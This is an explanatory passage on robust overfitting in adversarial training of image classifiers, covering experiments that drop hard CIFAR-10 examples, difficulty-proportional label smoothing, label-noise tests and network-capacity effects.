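If fitting hard examples causes robust overfitting, leaving them out should reduce it. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also tried label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the given class to the others. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a strong adaptive attack.

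| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Same smoothing for every example | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Smoothing in proportion to difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Removing a fifth of the training data improved robustness by 1.6 points, at a cost of 2.5 points of standard accuracy. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing gained more and cost almost nothing. It gives example i a target probability of

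$$1-(1-\lambda)s_i$$

for its labeled class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Here s_i is the example's difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest example. With λ = 0.6 and ten classes, for instance, the easiest example keeps its full label, while the hardest has a target of 0.6 for its own class and about 0.04 for each of the others. Smoothing every label by the same average amount barely helped, so the gain comes from treating hard examples differently.

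The method also improved robust accuracy on three other datasets. The largest gain was on SVHN, where accuracy under PGD rose from 52.9% to 76.5%. But under the stronger attack it rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%. Much of the apparent gain therefore probably came from making PGD less effective.

The hard examples are mostly not mislabeled. Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 are too rare to account for more than about 3% of the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training on these images alone gave 77.6% test accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest (78.5%), so their labels must be informative. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave only 19.9% accuracy without an attack and 8.7% with one, and the second figure is below the 10% expected from guessing. Adversarial training on the easiest images gave 61.6% and 39.6%. Hard images evidently contain patterns that predict the class, but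 few that still predict it under attack.

Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, which made about 4,500 of them wrong. Robust accuracy stayed close to the baseline during adversarial training, but it fell steadily when they randomized the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead. Paleka and Sanyal's experiment with human labeling mistakes gave results consistent with this for ordinary training.

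Which examples are hard also depends on the network. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 robust models of each of several architectures and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified at the most robust point in their training. The count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, the largest. Lee and Chung conclude that these images are unlearnable because of the networks' limited capacity, not because the data is corrupt. That must be true of the thousands of images that MobileNet-V2 cannot learn but WRN-34-10 can, though some of the remaining 1,559 may well be mislabeled.

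They also propose a mechanism for the damage, using a theoretical model in which some images have a robust feature that a small network cannot represent. All the labels are correct, but if the training targets for these images are confident, the network can fit them only by memorizing random noise in the images. This noise eventually outweighs the robust signal the network has learned. Uncertain targets prevent this. A small robust network may therefore have to leave an example unfitted even though a larger one could learn it robustly.

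It is doubtful how far any of this applies to ordinary training. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and by 0.7 at 4/255, but fell by 0.3 at 2/255. They used the same budget for training and testing each time, so these figures do not show how well an ordinary network trained without the hard images would withstand a larger attack.
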